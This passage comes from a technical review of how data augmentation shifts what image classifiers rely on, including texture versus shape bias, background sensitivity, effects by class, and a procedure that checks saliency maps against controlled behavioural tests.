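The most direct comparison of maps with behaviour comes from Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*. They outlined the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet pictures and added random noise either to the object or to the background. If $a_{\text{fg}}$ and $a_{\text{bg}}$ are a network's accuracies with noise on the object (foreground) and on the background, and $\bar a$ is their average, then its relative foreground sensitivity is

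$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{\text{bg}} - a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}$$

The score is a network's accuracy with noise on the background minus its accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy. Dividing by that gap keeps a network from scoring higher merely for being fragile or robust overall. With accuracies of 0.8 for a noisy background and 0.6 for a noisy object, the average is 0.7 and the largest possible gap is 0.6 (between 1.0 and 0.4), so the score is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. A positive score means that noise on the object does more harm.

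The scores differed widely between networks. DeiTs, which are vision transformers trained with heavy augmentation, scored much lower than ordinary vision transformers, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the augmentation may have made DeiTs more sensitive to backgrounds. But the ordinary transformers were also trained on more images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

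They then made Grad-CAM maps for the same networks and measured how well the highlighted regions overlapped the outlined objects. On average the overlap was similar for all the networks, despite the large differences in sensitivity to noise. Someone who had only the maps would have concluded that the networks used backgrounds to about the same extent.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measure, because Moayeri and colleagues kept only map values above 0.5, which discards weaker evidence in the background. The two tests also measure different things, since noise in the background can disturb features in cells over the object. But the maps were more informative about classes than about networks. Classification of ships was often more sensitive to noise in the background than to noise on the ship itself, and the maps with the poorest overlap highlighted water and coastlines.

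None of these studies applies both maps and behavioural tests to networks that differ only in augmentation, with several seeds for each regime. Moayeri and colleagues come closest, but their networks also differ in design, training objective or data.

### Texture and shape

Maps are least useful for telling texture from shape, because an animal's fur and its outline are in nearly the same place. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested reliance on each with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 22 per cent for a standard ResNet-50 and 96 per cent for people. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings reached 81 per cent.

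*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) used the same kind of test to compare ResNet-50 networks trained with more ordinary augmentations. All the networks in the table except the second and last were trained on standard random crops, which can be as small as 8 per cent of the image.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
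|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% |
| Centre crops only | 16.3% | 41.1% | 28.4% |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 10.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% |
| Cutout | 12.3% | 45.2% | 21.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 14.1% | 41.7% | 25.2% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise, with larger crops and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% |

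Random crops pushed the network towards texture, probably because a small crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps surface texture such as fur. This fits the polka dots that Shah and colleagues found. The last network gave more shape answers than texture answers, but its ImageNet accuracy was 71.1 per cent, compared with 76.6 per cent for the network trained with random crops only.

Shape bias can be misleading because it is a ratio. Rotation reduced both shape and texture answers but left the ratio almost unchanged. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network with 8 per cent shape answers and 2 per cent texture answers gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 per cent. They made separate pictures for shape and texture and measured how high the correct class ranked among all the network's classes.

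In a comparison of 32 ResNet-50s that differed in training strategy, augmentation by mixing or masking pictures increased the use of both shape and texture. Four of the eight networks trained this way also had augmentation that distorts texture, so mixing and masking may not explain the whole increase. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network, greatly raised shape bias on the older test but did not increase the use of either cue on the new one.

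Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original claim more directly. They object that the conflicting pictures spread texture over the background as well as the object, which gives it an unfair advantage. Instead of making cues compete, they weaken one at a time and record how much accuracy is left. These are the results for two ResNet-50s, as a percentage of each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures:

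| Weakened cue | Alteration | Basic augmentation | Modern training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | Shuffle a 3 × 3 grid of pieces | 83 | 94 |
| Local shape | Shuffle a 6 × 6 grid of pieces | 28 | 62 |
| Texture | Smooth surfaces but keep edges | 80 | 87 |
| Colour | Convert to grey | 92 | 95 |

The basic network depended far more on local shape than on texture. The modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy that remained after fine shuffling, but it combined stronger augmentation with longer training and other changes. Burgert and colleagues warn that some of their alterations resemble augmentations such as Cutout, so a network may do well because it was trained on similarly altered images.

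The effect of an augmentation can also depend on the network. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) tested networks that label every pixel of a picture. It found that training on stylised and computer-generated pictures generally shifted the networks from relying on texture towards relying on shape, but the size and direction of the shift varied with the network's design and the augmentation.

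### Why augmentation changes the features a network learns

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, argue that augmentation changes which features are easy to learn. If most pictures of cows contain grass, a network can learn to recognise the grass and memorise the few cows in deserts. Blurring the training pictures weakens the fine texture of the grass, so the cow becomes easier to learn. They added a misleading feature to CIFAR-10 pictures and moved it randomly by up to two pixels in each round of training. This made the feature harder to learn and significantly improved test performance, even though no other pixels changed.

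In a more recent theory, *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) assume that each class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aeroplane, and that either is enough to identify it. They prove that a simple three-layer network trained without augmentation learns only one of them well. Once that feature gives the right answer on nearly all the training pictures, further training does little to teach the network the other. If augmentation sometimes removes a feature, as Cutout or cropping can, the network has to learn both. On test pictures with only one of the features, the network trained without augmentation is wrong about half the time, while the one trained with it is almost never wrong.

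The theorem applies to an idealised network with a very large number of classes. The paper supports its two-feature assumption with Grad-CAM maps in which a ResNet-50 highlights separate parts of aeroplanes, but the maps don't show that either part would be enough alone. Covering the nose in one copy of each picture and the tail in another would test whether it is. A network trained without augmentation should fail on one of the copies, while a network trained with augmentation should classify both correctly.

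Learning more features isn't always an improvement, since the extra feature may be a spider web.

### Classes that gain and classes that lose

An augmentation can help one class and harm another. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent*, trained at least five networks per regime on CIFAR-100. With one ResNet design, Mixup raised average accuracy from 78.89 to 80.38 per cent, improving 76 classes but making 24 worse. Accuracy rose by 7.33 points for beetles and fell by 6.67 for dolphins. These are the largest gain and loss among the 100 classes, so chance probably exaggerates them, and some of the smallest losses may only reflect differences between random seeds. With CutMix, 13 classes got worse.

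On ImageNet, *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (2023) reports that augmentation can lower accuracy on individual classes by as much as 20 per cent. Most of the affected classes are ambiguous, tend to appear together with another class, or differ from another class only in fine details. Augmentation shifts the network towards one of two closely related classes. Many of the apparent losses disappear when images can have more than one correct label.

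Splitting a map comparison by class is cheap, and the classes whose accuracy changed most are a sensible place to start looking.

### From a map difference to a behavioural test

Maps are cheap to make for thousands of pictures, so they are useful for deciding what to test. A procedure for comparing an augmented regime with a baseline could go as follows:

1. Train several networks under each regime and divide the test pictures into two halves, one for finding cues and one for testing them.
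2. Apply the permutation test for maps to each picture in the first half, and keep the pictures on which the regimes differ by more than seed noise.
3. Look through those pictures class by class, and write down the suspected cue and which regime should depend on it more.
4. Design an alteration that removes the cue and a control alteration that does similar damage but leaves the cue in place.
5. Apply both alterations to pictures from the second half, and record the outputs of every network.

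The control should match the alteration in everything except the cue:

| Suspected cue | Alteration | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Red feathers | Change the bird's hue | Change its brightness by the same average amount per pixel |
| Water behind a duck | Paste in a background from another class | Paste in water from another duck picture |
| A dog's ears | Cover the ears | Cover an equal area of its body |

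Let $p_j(x)$ be the probability that network $j$ gives the correct class for picture $x$. Its reliance on the cue, averaged over $n$ pictures, is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p_j(x_i^{\text{control}}) - p_j(x_i^{\text{cue removed}})\Big]$$

The control can change the conclusion:

| | Original | Control | Cue removed | Total fall | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
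| Augmented | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Augmentation made the network more robust to damage in general but did not reduce its reliance on the cue, even though the total fall more than halved. The same kind of permutation test can then compare $D_j$ between regimes. Label mixing lowers confidence and can shrink $D_j$ by itself, so it is worth repeating the calculation with accuracy in place of probability.

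The edits also need checking. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) warns that any set of edits covers only some of the shortcuts in real data, and that an edit can change the content that determines the label without anyone noticing. If people can no longer identify the bird after its colour changes, a drop in the network's confidence is not evidence that it relies on a shortcut.

When the maps differ but $D$ does not, the suspected cue may be wrong, or the map difference may not affect the output. The network may also fall back on a second cue, which removing both cues together would reveal. The second step screens out the opposite case, where two regimes use different cues in the same place. To detect it, the same networks should also classify a random sample of images, chosen whether or not their maps differ, in greyscale, with smoothed textures and with shuffled patches.
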